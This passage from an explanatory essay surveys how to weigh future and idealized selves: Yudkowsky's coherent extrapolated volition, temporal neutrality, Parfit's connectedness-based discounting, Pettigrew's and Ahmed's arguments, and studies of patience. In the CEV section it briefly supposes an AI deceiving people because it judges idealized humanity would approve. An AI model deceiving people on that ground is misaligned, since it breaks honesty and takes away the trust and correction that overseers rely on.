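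That has a drawback, because learning about one's own values is often useful. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that it improves decisions when the time and effort involved are negligible. The proof treats a person's present values as provisional guesses about what they ultimately want, so it applies to finding out what one wants, not to having one want replaced by another. A rule that discounts all change equally does not distinguish between the two. It seems better to treat distance as a warning sign whose importance depends on what else we know about how the future self came about.

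### Telling a warning from a command

Many judgments can be worded as either a command or a warning. "Fill the world with cheesecake" is a command, and "don't leave the world with anything less than as much cheesecake as possible" sounds like a warning, but they describe the same goal. On the invented numbers, rewording the command as a warning would raise its force from 3 to 59.

If we define a warning as a judgment in favour of leaving things as they are, then whether a judgment counts as a warning depends on what people take the default to be. Imagine two versions of Fernando's pension scheme. In the first, a tenth of his pension goes to charity unless he opts out, and in the second, it goes to charity only if he signs a form. A distant Fernando who favoured the charities would be warning him not to opt out in the first version and commanding him to sign up in the second. It would be odd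 if that difference gave the distant Fernando's opinion many times more weight in one version than in the other.

Yudkowsky's remarks about narrow ranges of futures suggest a better test, which doesn't mention a default. A statement is a warning if it rules out a small part of what could happen, and a command if it rules out nearly everything. The demand for as much cheesecake as possible rules out every future with only a moderate amount, so it is a command regardless of its wording. The test requires a way to measure how large a range of futures is, and it doesn't help Fernando, who has only two options.

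For choices like his, one could ask instead which option he could reverse later. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where it can't predict what humanity will decide, and heeding a mistaken warning often causes only a delay. But doing nothing can close off options too. Someone who keeps putting off having a child may find it is too late. If their distant self urges them to hurry, this looks like a command, but it may deserve the weight Yudkowsky gives to warnings, because they could not undo the delay. The asymmetry between warnings and commands is easier to defend as a preference for keeping options open than as a preference for inaction.

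### Whether the discount would have blocked moral progress

A slaveholder in 1800 might have used this view to dismiss the idealized self who would free his slaves. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage. He wants the AI to extrapolate far enough to find practices that seem as normal today as slavery once did but would horrify us if we understood them. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

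The view can allow for much of this. People in 1800 could understand the case against slavery, and many had already accepted it. A slaveholder might have found it outrageous, but he could understand it, so his better self was at medium distance at most. "Stop enslaving people" is also a warning, and so keeps most of its force. The discount hinders reforms more when they require people to build something new. Freed people needed schools and votes as well as an end to slavery, and a remote self's call for schools and votes would count as a command.

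Idealizing a little at a time might help here. A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* suggests doing this and approving each step from the position the last one reached, and Carlsmith finds this reasonable. A society that made one reform would then judge the next from its new position, and a change that was once remote could become close. But this doesn't help the people who suffer in the meantime, and small steps can also lead to a bad outcome.

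The objection also assumes that the later judgment is the better one. Forethought warns that modern values shaped the people who now judge history, so naturally they see a trend towards those values as progress. The trend may owe a lot to which countries industrialized first or won wars, or to economic conditions that won't last. This gives us little reason to doubt that abolition was right, but it does mean we can't assume that whatever comes later, or after more reflection, is an improvement.

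### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky expected to replace his three ad hoc measures with something more elegant. Before he published the essay, he also came to think that the rules for influence might make it too hard for people to agree on large improvements to the programmers' first design. He therefore moved the rules from the AI's starting instructions to a list of features that humanity might choose later, but left the original passage in to show that he was still working on the problem.

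His later account, the Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, drops spread, muddle and distance. In it, the AI acts where most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree and leaves other matters alone. For example, it would keep paperclip-making machines from destroying everyone but would not interfere with pizza toppings. The article says that nobody should try this with the first advanced AI they build. It also discusses the option of having one person look at the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", which would give someone in the present a veto over even the most remote selves.

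A companion article, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, considers how a self changed but not how far. If a pill would make someone think murder was right, murder would still be wrong, and their opinion after taking it would be no guide. The article also separates valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that disrupts the brain. How a self changed is a better test than how far, since a pill can corrupt someone in an afternoon and a sound education can take decades. This test leaves open which arguments are valid, which the article answers by appealing to conditions that people would endorse.

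Some recent writers on AI want firmer limits. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at more immediate goals and doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent end point. *Position* (2026) proposes constraints, including honesty, that no extrapolated wish may override. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception. *Position* would forbid this however strong the approval. A discount for distance would make the deception less likely, but a strong enough wish could still outweigh the discount.

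## Equal weight for every time of life

Someone who discounts remote idealized selves can still treat every period of their actual life alike. *Temporal neutrality* is the view that the timing of an event in a life does not in itself affect how much the event matters. On this view, a toothache at seventy is as bad as an equally painful one tomorrow, and it is a mistake to skip the dentist merely because the drilling would come sooner than the toothache it would prevent.

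### Why a date is no reason

Sidgwick gave the classic statement: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". By "as such" he meant that timing alone should not count. People could still prefer a present good because it is more certain, or a later one because they will be better able to enjoy it. Suppose a holiday would be worth 10 to someone this year and 12 in ten years, but there is only a 75% chance that they will still be fit to travel. The later holiday is then worth 9, so someone who weighs all times equally goes now. If they were sure to stay fit and still went now, only because it is sooner, they would show *near-bias*, which Sidgwick thought unreasonable.

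Sidgwick was a hedonist, but he thought this principle fitted any account of what is good for a person. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, points out that the principle even allows someone to want the good parts of life to come last, provided an upward course makes the whole life better.

John Rawls rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism but agreed with him that every time of life deserves equal weight. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* describes this as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), traced the neglect of one's future to a failure to see the present as just one time among others.

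These philosophers all treat a mere difference in date as arbitrary. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, tests this idea with the example of Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than pain on other days, though it feels the same. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday than with anaesthetic on Monday. That seems irrational, but the reason is hard to state. If "arbitrary" means "gives no reason for a preference", then calling dates arbitrary assumes much of what the argument has to prove. Garfield's preferences don't contradict each other, and followers of Hume think basic preferences need no reasons at all. A defender of near-bias could also agree that it doesn't matter whether pain falls on a Monday, but say that its closeness to the present does matter, much as a parent cares more about their own child's pain than a stranger's.

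### Why compensation needs the same person

Neutralists have a second argument, which Brink develops in most detail. Suppose a woman gives up 5 units of benefit at thirty and gains 8 at sixty. She bears the loss but also receives the gain, so she is better off overall. If the 8 went to a stranger, she would just have lost 5. This explains how Rawls and Robert Nozick could accept trade-offs within a life but object to the similar trade-offs utilitarians make between people.

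The argument depends on treating the whole person as the one who loses and gains. Sidgwick noticed that if an egoist asks why he should give up his happiness for someone else's, we can ask him why he should give up a present pleasure for a future one. If we count the woman at thirty as a separate party, she loses 5 and gets nothing back, because the 8 goes to someone else, the woman at sixty. Pointing out that they are the same person helps only if being the same person is what matters, and Parfit denied that it is.

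Brink replies that a person's temporal parts are poorly suited to such a bargain. A momentary self doesn't last long enough to act or be repaid. Longer stretches of a life overlap, so any moment belongs to countless stretches, and nothing determines which one is owed compensation. He compares the stretches to the strands of a rope, and the present self to officials who act for a whole nation. This is a good case for treating the whole person as the unit, but someone who shares Parfit's doubts could accept that the unit is convenient and still ask why it should determine what they care about.

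Even if identity matters, compensation doesn't establish equal weight. A woman who counts later goods at half their size will refuse to give up 5 for 8, but will give up 5 for 11, and the 11 fully compensates her. The argument explains why that sacrifice makes sense, but doesn't show that she was wrong to refuse the smaller gain or that she should aim for the largest total. A life with one period at 9 and another at 3 has a higher total than a life with both at 5, but someone with equal concern for both periods might choose the second life because its worst period is better. Temkin (2009) suggests that philosophers' emphasis on the separateness of persons may have led some of them to confuse compensation with moral balancing.

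### Benefits and preferences

Temporal neutrality can mean two things. *Neutrality about benefits* is the view that a benefit of a given size counts the same whenever it occurs. *Neutrality about preferences* is the view that a person's preferences at all times count equally in determining what they should choose. Sidgwick's axiom is about benefits, and Podgorski limits his discussion to pleasures and pains. Giving every self the same weight in Pettigrew's average is a form of neutrality about preferences.

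A hedonist can accept neutrality about benefits and reject neutrality about preferences. If Fernando at sixty-six would feel a pang each time a tenth of his pension went to charity, the hedonist counts those pangs fully, but gives no weight to the older Fernando's view that his children should have had the money or to the younger Fernando's view that they should not.

Neutrality about preferences also doesn't follow if we say that people benefit from getting what they want. A pleasure occurs at one time, but a preference can be held at one time and be about another. Aneri at twenty-five, for example, has views about the work she will be doing at fifty. Someone could hold that each year goes well to the extent that the person likes it while living it. They would count a good year equally at any age, but would ignore what Aneri at twenty-five thinks of her life at fifty.

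This can change which job is better. Suppose the later Aneri would value police work at 12 instead of 18. If her past, present and later selves get equal weight, police work scores (2 + 2 + 12)/3, or about 5.3, and conservation work is better, with 6. If the job lies entirely in the future and only her attitudes while doing it count, police work is better, by 12 to 6.

Giving each self's preferences equal weight doesn't guarantee neutrality about when benefits occur either. Suppose a life has three periods, and the self in each period gives full value to a pleasure in its own period, half value to one a period away and a quarter to one two periods away. If we add up the three selves' values, a pleasure in the middle period is worth 2 and the same pleasure in the first or last period is worth 1.75, so weighting the selves equally favours middle age.

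Nagel saw that conflicting ideals were a special problem for neutrality. He thought neutrality could handle changes of preference that the person regards with indifference. But he doubted that it applied to someone who expects to hold values they now find pernicious, and who will by then find their present values pernicious.

Brink extends neutrality to such cases by counting only worthwhile ideals. If one of the conflicting ideals is worthless, it doesn't count, and if both are worthless, the person should look for a better one. If both are good, as when success in sport would ruin someone's later career, they should pursue the first in a way that leaves room for the second. Where no compromise is possible, he would accept partial success at both, or a coin toss to decide which one to pursue wholeheartedly.

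Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, also gives a person's selves equal moral worth but doesn't average their values. She thinks the present self must protect what any later self would need to pursue its own values, such as health and education. A young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education that would allow a different one. This spares the athlete from having to predict what they will value. The approach helps Aneri less, since either job could leave her healthy, educated and free to resign.

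### What equal weights recommend to Aneri

With equal weights and Pettigrew's original numbers, Aneri should join the police, since police work scores about 7.3 and conservation work 6. Each score includes only the selves who would actually live that life. Bykvist (2006) defends this kind of restriction in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, arguing that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant.

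The result also depends on whether each self or each year gets equal weight. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, an article on well-being and changing attitudes, follows Bykvist in assuming that a person's selves all last equally long, in which case the choice makes no difference. But suppose Aneri holds her original values for ten years of adult life and a police officer's values for the next forty. If each year counts equally, the officer's values get four fifths of the weight and police work scores 14.8. Weighting by years fits temporal neutrality better, because a change of values shouldn't give a short period as much weight as a long one. It also makes it much easier for later values to outweigh earlier ones.

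### Adapting to bad circumstances

Pettigrew objects that equal weighting too often requires people to change their values to suit their surroundings. In his simplest case, the world will be the same whatever the person does, but they can learn to like it more. If their later self would then give it a higher value, *n* instead of *m*, adapting raises the average, so equal weighting requires it.

In a harder case, a person could reduce the oppression in their society through activism, or leave it as it is and come to value it. Pettigrew gives the options these values, where *m* < *n* < *k*:

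| Option | Past self | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the oppression | *m* | *m* | *k* |
| Work to reduce it | *n* | *n* | *n* |

With equal weights, adapting scores (2*m* + *k*)/3 and activism scores *n*. Adapting therefore wins whenever *k* exceeds 3*n* − 2*m*, that is, whenever *k* − *n* is more than twice *n* − *m*. If activism would achieve little, *n* is close to *m*, and even a modest gain from adapting is enough for it to win.

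The condition becomes easier to meet as the future gets longer. If *m* is 2 and *n* is 6, *k* has to exceed 14 when there is one later self, but only 7 when there are eight. Aneri's choice has the same structure, and her *k* of 18 is well above 14. A neutralist who wants her to join the police but doesn't want the activist to give up must find another difference between the two cases.

The obvious reason to discount the adapted activist's judgment is that it rests on bad values. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. If we exclude the self who has come to approve of the oppression, adapting is worth only *m* and activism comes out better. Brink's restriction to worthwhile ideals would give the same result.

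But this requires a standard for judging values that doesn't come from the person's own selves. Brink is willing to supply one, but relying on such a standard is awkward for subjectivists. They could borrow one from morality, but that would explain only why making peace with oppression is wrong, not why it is bad for the person, who may be much happier.

Excluding bad values also makes it hard to insist on equal weight for the rest. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but expects to prefer giving it to charity once she retires. Burri thinks it reasonable to give the later Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better. If approving of oppression reduces a self's weight to zero, it seems odd that ordinary selfishness should not reduce it at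 all.

The neutralist should exclude only the person's bad values, not their other interests. A man who has come to admire a brutal government can still get toothache, and neutrality about benefits gives his toothache full weight.

Excluding bad values doesn't help where the surroundings are harmless. Pettigrew imagines someone who abandons their values just because others would be easier to satisfy. We may suspect that such a person was never very committed, and say that they have sold out. A neutralist can answer that adapting is often sensible, as when a painter who is losing her sight learns to care more about music. That reply is fair when the loss can't be avoided, but weaker when a tiresome treatment could save her sight and she would end up slightly more satisfied if she went blind and took up the piano. Equal weights could imply that she should refuse the treatment.

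### Alienation from one's own choices

Equal weights do have the practical advantage of staying fixed throughout life. People who always favour their present self will change the weights as that self changes. Pettigrew imagines Aneri a few days into police training, when she still prefers a future with some autonomy at work. She might pay a little to secure that future and then, once her values have changed, pay again to switch to one with less autonomy that she could have had for nothing. Fixed weights can't cause such reversals, and giving all selves the same weight seems to him the only principled way to fix the weights.

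Pettigrew doesn't think such losses show she is irrational. She may never face that pair of offers, and the fixed preferences that would protect her from them could serve her worse in other choices. He also thinks fixed, equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions. He shares few memories, beliefs or values with the person he will be in fifty years. If he had to give that future self as much weight as his present one, the resulting recommendations would feel like demands from outside.

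Critics of utilitarianism make a similar complaint about having to count strangers' interests equally with one's own. A utilitarian can answer that morality requires people to look beyond their own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this answer doesn't work here, because it is neither immoral nor confused to make decisions about one's own life from one's present point of view.

Brink disagrees because he thinks the person making the choice is the whole person, extended over time, so being true to oneself means respecting all of one's reasonable ideals and not just the current ones. The later self can also complain of alienation. Viganò thinks it would be inauthentic for a later self with different core principles to keep carrying out an earlier self's plans. If Aneri refuses police work to stay true to her present values, she will never become the officer who might have complained. But Fernando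 at sixty-six will exist whatever he chooses now, and may feel that a stranger is giving away his pension.

The alienation objection is more convincing against neutrality about preferences than against neutrality about benefits. Few people feel estranged from a decision because it took account of how much their knees will hurt at seventy, and a student's sense that old age is remote is a poor argument against saving for it. A committed socialist has a stronger complaint if she is asked to moderate her politics now because she will probably be a conservative at sixty. Her present convictions seem to lose their point if she must give them no more weight than those she holds at other times of her life.

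### Putting different selves on one scale

"Equal weight" has no definite meaning until we can compare how strongly different selves value things. For instance, if we halved the later Aneri's numbers, conservation work would rank first even though the three weights stayed equal.

Decision theorists can measure one self's values through gambles. They assign two arbitrary numbers, say 0 and 1, to the outcomes that self likes least and most. If the self is indifferent between having a particular job and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the job gets 0.7. This procedure fixes the relative spacing of that self's values, but doesn't show whether a value of 0.7 reflects a stronger or weaker preference than another self's 0.7.

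Pettigrew considers several ways to connect the scales. One uses what the economist John Harsanyi called *empathetic preferences*, in which someone compares being one person with one outcome to being another person with a different outcome. Aneri could compare being her present self working in conservation to being her later self working in the police. But she would have to imagine her later self's values accurately, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't do this before an experience that will change what they value.

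The *zero-one rule* assumes that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad for them and their best equally good. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who imagines worse and worse outcomes. Suppose his worst outcome is at first −10, his best is 10 and a lemon ice cream is 1. The rule scores the ice cream at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Michael then imagines an outcome at −90, the ice cream's score rises to 0.91, though he likes it no more than before.

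Another proposal, which Pettigrew adapts from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty, is to find two outcomes that both selves value to the same degree. Aneri's preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla may well survive police training, but any complete outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream also includes a career, which she will come to value differently. At most, the gap in value between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, and that fixes the size of the units but not the zero point.

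The zero point matters because the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police. If the same selves existed whatever she chose, and had the same values, shifting one self's numbers by a constant would affect every option equally. Here, subtracting 10 from the officer's numbers turns her 18 into 8 and lowers the score for police work from about 7.3 to 4, while conservation work stays at 6.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare changes in value over time with differences in value at one time. Suppose Aneri now values police work at 2 and judges that its value to her will rise by as much as the gap between two outcomes she now values at 20 and 4. That is a rise of 16, to 18. A second comparison of this kind, about an outcome the officer values differently, fixes both the units and the zero point of the officer's scale. Aneri only has to judge whether two differences are equal, not the absolute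 strength of a desire, and Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask this of people.

The comparison would be easiest for someone who had been through the change and remembered what she used to want, but Aneri has to choose beforehand. She could ask serving officers how much their attitudes shifted, but they may misremember, and hers may shift by a different amount. So Paul's doubts about imagining one's later values still count somewhat against this solution. The gambles may also mislead, because a person deciding whether to become a parent may worry about the risk of turning into someone they dislike. Their reluctance to gamble would then reflect that worry as well as how much they value the outcomes.

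Burri argues that the theory would give Aneri limited guidance even if she had all the numbers, because its rational requirements let her choose the weights. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) still leaves open whether the self making the decision should count for more than the others.

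## Less weight for selves less connected to the present one

Anyone who rejects equal weights needs a reason to count one self more than another, and a difference in date alone looks like a poor reason. People usually have more in common with who they will be next year than with who they will be in forty years, and Derek Parfit thought they could rationally care more about the nearer self for that reason.

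### Why concern might come in degrees

The argument starts from a view about what it takes for a person to go on existing. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) contrasts two such views. On the Simple View, being the same person is a special fact, separate from any facts about bodies and minds, which holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, it consists only in bodily and psychological continuity. Most of us already take something like the Complex View of nations. We think that once we know how far the Norman Conquest changed England's people and government, there is no further fact to discover about whether the same nation survived.

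Parfit grants that someone who takes the Complex View can still say that all their future selves are equally theirs, but he considers this as trivial as saying that all our relatives are equally our relatives. A mother is still a closer relative than a remote cousin. Similarly, memory, intention and character connect a person more strongly to some parts of their life than to others. Parfit then assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less. Many people reason this way about families and think they owe a remote cousin less help than a sister.

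In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit applied the idea to concern for one's own future. In the main passage, which Ahmed (2018) quotes in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, he writes that continuity and connectedness both give him reason to be specially concerned about his future. Because connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods, he concludes, "I can rationally care less about my further future".

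We may give less weight to less connected selves, but need not, and this permission depends on connectedness being one of the things that matter. Someone could accept the Complex View and still hold that only continuity matters, so that every self in an ordinary life would count equally. Parfit said in 1973 that the Complex View makes such moral claims more plausible but does not entail them.

If both relations matter, the discount has a limit. Ahmed considers a simple way to combine them:

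weight = (1 − λ) × connectedness + λ × continuity

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the importance of continuity. Continuity equals 1 throughout an ordinary life, so if λ is 0.5, a self who keeps only a fifth of a person's present connections still has a weight of 0.6.

It is also unclear how to measure connectedness. Parfit counts direct connections, and calls two selves strongly connected if they share at least half as many connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Nulty (2026), in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, objects that counting connections ignores what they are about. A professor's wish to finish a book ties together many of her other plans and shapes who she will be, while a child's wish for a ride in an aeroplane does neither. On Nulty's view, two people could have equally many connections to their later selves even if one had a more unified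 life.

### Time and uncertainty

Parfit described his proposal as a discount rate with respect to weakening connections, "not with respect to time itself." Connections usually weaken over time, but he noted that an old man can be closer to himself in childhood than to himself in youth. Similarly, a woman about to join a strict religious order may be less connected to herself next year than her unchanging brother is to himself in ten years.

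The discount is also separate from doubt about whether the future self will exist. Pettigrew imagines preferring one block of chocolate today to two in a week, although he would enjoy each block equally. If his only reason were that he might die first, he would have to think he had at least an even chance of dying that week. Uncertainty explains some of our impatience, but Pettigrew thinks it explains rather little.

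*Discounting* can mean giving less weight to a later outcome because it will do less good, or giving less weight to the good itself. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000) distinguishes the two. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety, by which time he probably won't enjoy rollercoasters. He can refuse for that reason without giving his older self less weight. Parfit's argument is relevant only if Erik would enjoy the trip as much at ninety as he would now but still cares less about it.

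### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example is about a change of ideals. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs her, and to regard the man who begs as only his later self. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke it.

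Normally, the person to whom we made a promise can release us from it. Parfit explains exceptions, as when someone asks a friend never to give them cigarettes and later pleads for one, by saying that addiction clouds judgment. The middle-aged husband is thinking clearly, but his wife may still feel that only the young man could release her and that the young man no longer exists, much as a dead man can't release us from a promise to help his children. Parfit thinks she may find that this view expresses more of the truth than simply saying that the two are the same person, though he doesn't say that she has to see it this way.

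The husband presumably remembers his youth, so if the wife is right, a loss of shared values can matter even where memory is intact. But the example may persuade us partly because the young man's cause is good. Suppose instead that a selfish young landowner fears becoming generous, and makes his wife promise to block any gift to the peasants. At fifty, now generous, he asks her to release him from the promise. Few people would want her to refuse, though his values have changed just as much. We seem to be judging which self has the better values as well as how closely the two selves are connected, as Burri did when she gave more weight to the charitable older Fernanda.

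### Shared values and Fernando's pension

Pettigrew takes the nobleman example to show that shared values are a kind of connectedness. He proposes that, other things being equal, a self should have less weight the further its values are from those of the person choosing. Only values that bear on the choice count, so there is no reason to ignore a future self just because it disagrees with the chooser about some outlandish possibility that none of the options could bring about.

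Pettigrew uses this to explain why Fernando should sign up to give a tenth of his pension to charity. If the retired Fernando got less weight only because he shared few memories with the present one, he could still outweigh him by having a strong enough preference. Suppose the present Fernando prefers signing by 4 units and has a raw weight of 1 (before the weights are scaled to add up to 1). Suppose also that the retired Fernando has a raw weight of 0.5, and ignore past selves. If the retired Fernando prefers not signing by 6, this counts for 3 and Fernando signs. If he prefers it by 25, it counts for 12.5 and Fernando doesn't sign. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for Fernando to give in just because his older self had become more extreme. On his proposal, the older self loses weight as his preference grows, and the two effects balance.

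Whether they balance depends on how fast the weight falls. If the retired self's weight were 1 divided by the strength of his preference, that preference would always count for 1, and Fernando would sign. If it were 1 divided by the square root of that strength, a preference of 25 would have a weight of 0.2 and count for 5, which is enough to stop him from signing. So Pettigrew needs the weight to fall fairly steeply as the preference gets stronger.

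With a steep discount, the person would do roughly what they would have done by consulting only their present values. When the two selves agree, the future self's weight hardly affects the decision, and when they strongly disagree, the future self has almost no weight.

A strong preference can also come from need. If the retired Fernando were ill and wanted the money for treatment, it would be cruel to give him less weight because he wanted it so badly. Pettigrew could reply that the present Fernando also wants his older self to be treated, so their values don't conflict. That is fair if he does want this. But if he cares little about what happens to him in old age, his indifference increases the distance between the two selves, which is then a reason to give the sick man less weight.

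### Aneri's weights

Aneri's later self, the police officer, is distant from her in both time and values. Suppose she gives her past self a raw weight of 0.5, her present self 1 and the officer 0.4. The weights total 1.9, so the officer's share is about 0.21, which is below the quarter that would make police work the better choice. Aneri therefore declines police work, which scores about 5.4, compared with 6 for conservation work.

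With the other two weights fixed, the officer's raw weight would have to be above 0.5 to change the result. Pettigrew says that for Aneri to choose a job she now dislikes, the rise in her satisfaction has to be large and the discount small. The number of later selves also matters. If there were two officers, with raw weights of 0.4 and 0.3, they would together have about 0.32 of the total weight, and Aneri should join the police.

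Parfit says we can choose when to speak of a new self, much as we choose when to say that medieval England ended. It would be odd if Aneri's choice depended on whether we described one later self or two. She could avoid this problem by weighting each year according to its connectedness to her present self, but even a heavy discount may leave a long future in the police with enough weight to decide the matter. Forty years as an officer, at a raw weight of only 0.1 each, add up to 4. If she has held her present values for ten adult years, those years add up to at most 10. The officer would therefore have at least 4/14 of the total, or about 0.29.

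### Ahmed's objection

Ahmed thinks that people who discount in Parfit's way will act against their own interests, because some connections fade faster than others. A person may forget by the evening what they saw on the way to work but keep the same sense of humour for decades. He compares the mind to a lump of equal numbers of polonium-212 atoms, which decay very quickly, and uranium-235 atoms, which decay very slowly. The lump loses many atoms at first, and fewer once most of the polonium has gone. Connectedness likewise falls quickly at first and then slowly.

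In his illustration, memories and character traits matter equally, and a person loses 50% of her memories and 20% of her traits each day. He admits that these rates are unrealistically fast. Her connectedness is 0.65 after one day, about 0.45 after two and 0.32 after three. Delaying a good from the first day to the second multiplies its value by 0.68, while delaying it from the second to the third multiplies it by 0.72, so she is more impatient about a delay that starts sooner.

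This can reverse her preferences. Suppose a day's delay multiplies value by 0.5 and two days' delay multiplies it by 0.4. On Monday she can choose between three units of pleasure on Tuesday and five on Wednesday. The three are worth 1.5 to her (3 × 0.5) and the five are worth 2.0 (5 × 0.4), so she prefers to wait. On Tuesday the three are available at once and worth 3, while the five are still a day away and worth 2.5, so she now prefers the three. The experience is familiar. Parfit (1984) quotes David Hume saying that a year ahead he always resolves to prefer the greater good, but that he is drawn to the present one as the time approaches.

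A trader could leave her worse off by getting her to swap twice. She starts with the three units, and on Monday the trader offers to swap them for the five if she gives up 0.2 units of pleasure that day. The swap is worth 0.5 to her, so she agrees. On Tuesday, he offers to swap them back for another 0.2, and she agrees. She ends up with the three units she started with, minus the 0.4 she gave up. This couldn't happen if each day's delay halved a pleasure's value, because the five units would then be worth only 1.25 to her on Monday and she would prefer the three all along. But connectedness falls at a constant rate like this only if all connections fade equally fast.

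A defender might follow Nulty and give trivial memories less weight. If memories had a weight of 0.1 and traits 0.9, the two ratios in Ahmed's illustration would be about 0.78 and 0.79, so the person in it would be less likely to reverse her preferences. But the ratios would still differ, and Ahmed proves that they differ whenever any connections that matter fade at different rates. Giving weight to continuity doesn't help either, because continuity then acts like a connection that never fades.

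The woman in the first example could protect herself by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first. Ahmed describes a case where foresight doesn't help. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she counts a Thursday unit as 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but on Tuesday she counts it as only 0.2. On Monday, she can trade 20 of her Wednesday units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, she can trade 40 of her Thursday units for 10 more on Wednesday. The last two columns show how much each outcome is worth to her on Monday and on Tuesday, in Wednesday units.

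| Offers she accepts | Wednesday | Thursday | Worth on Monday | Worth on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Only Monday's | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Only Tuesday's | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

On each day, she does better by her own standards at the time if she accepts the offer, whatever she does on the other day. So she accepts both offers, and has less well-being on both Wednesday and Thursday than if she had refused them. Ahmed concludes that such preferences are plausibly irrational, and that Parfit's argument therefore fails to justify them.

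### Whether exploitable people are irrational

Ahmed's argument requires Alice to discount in the same pattern every day. Pettigrew denies that rationality demands this. Alice may be more connected to the next day's self on the day her first child is born than on a day when nothing much happens. But Pettigrew accepts that many days are alike, and that people who discount by connectedness will sometimes be open to this kind of loss.

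He denies that this makes them irrational. Anyone whose preferences change can be exploited, like Aneri when her values shift during police training and she pays twice, but it would be strange to call people irrational merely for changing their minds.

He contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet, can be led into a pair of bets that lose at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Some consistent beliefs would serve the person better on average across all the bets they might face. We can work out that average because the value of winning or losing money stays fixed. When preferences change, there is no fixed standard for working out which set does best.

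Alice's table gives Pettigrew some support. It is structured like a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday both prefer 60 and 60 to 50 and 50. When two people lose out in this way, many philosophers say that each acted rationally but that they lacked a binding agreement.

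But we usually expect one person to coordinate better than two strangers. If the whole person makes each choice, as Brink thinks, then Alice has failed to act as one agent. So the force of Ahmed's objection depends on how far we should treat a person's selves like different people, which is the question Parfit raised. Either way, Alice has a good reason to commit herself in advance if she can.

### Experiments on connectedness and patience

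Psychologists have tested whether people care less about selves they feel less connected to. In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), Bartels and Rips asked participants to rate how connected two parts of their own lives were. The more connected participants rated the two parts, the less they discounted benefits over the interval between them, whether the benefit was money or something like good days at work. In three further studies, participants read about characters who changed drastically at different points in their lives. When participants divided money over time on these characters' behalf, they allocated more of it to the time before the change.

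Urminsky and Bartels report in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation* that felt connectedness to future selves drops more between now and a future date than between two future dates the same distance apart. Discounting usually follows a similar pattern, which is also what Ahmed expected from connections that fade at different rates.

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tested whether connectedness affects patience in an experiment with 141 university students who were a week or two from graduating. Of these, 77 read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and the other 64 read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. Both passages said that daily life would change a lot. Each student then chose, eight times, between a $120 gift card in a week and one worth $120 to $240 in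 a year. One student would receive the card they had chosen in one of the eight decisions, picked at random, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

Students who had read that their identity would change picked the earlier card more often. Some choices involved large sacrifices, since taking $120 over $189 meant giving up a gain of more than 57% for waiting a year. Bartels says the effect was not due to expected changes in income, free time or tastes, or to greater uncertainty about the future. In another of the paper's five studies, connectedness predicted participants' choices three weeks later.

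In Social Science Space's *Hal Hershfield on How We Perceive Our Future Selves* (2023), the psychologist Hal Hershfield, who credits Parfit as an influence, describes how he measures connectedness. He shows people pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and asks which pair best represents them and their future self. In brain scans, participants' neural activity when they thought about their future selves looked a lot like their activity when they thought about another person. In large American surveys, people who felt more connected to their future selves also saved more and reported better health, even after he accounted for age, education, income and gender.

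Hershfield also took part in a field experiment with 50,000 customers of a Mexican bank. Half got a standard message about saving, and the other half got the same message with a chance to see an aged picture of themselves. The second group was 16% more likely to contribute to a personal pension. This doesn't show that connectedness was the cause, because the picture was meant to make the older self more vivid, and Urminsky and Bartels treat vividness as separate from continuity. Hershfield also found that four times as many people signed up to save $5 a day as signed up to save the same amount described as $150 a month, so wording alone can affect saving much more than the picture did.

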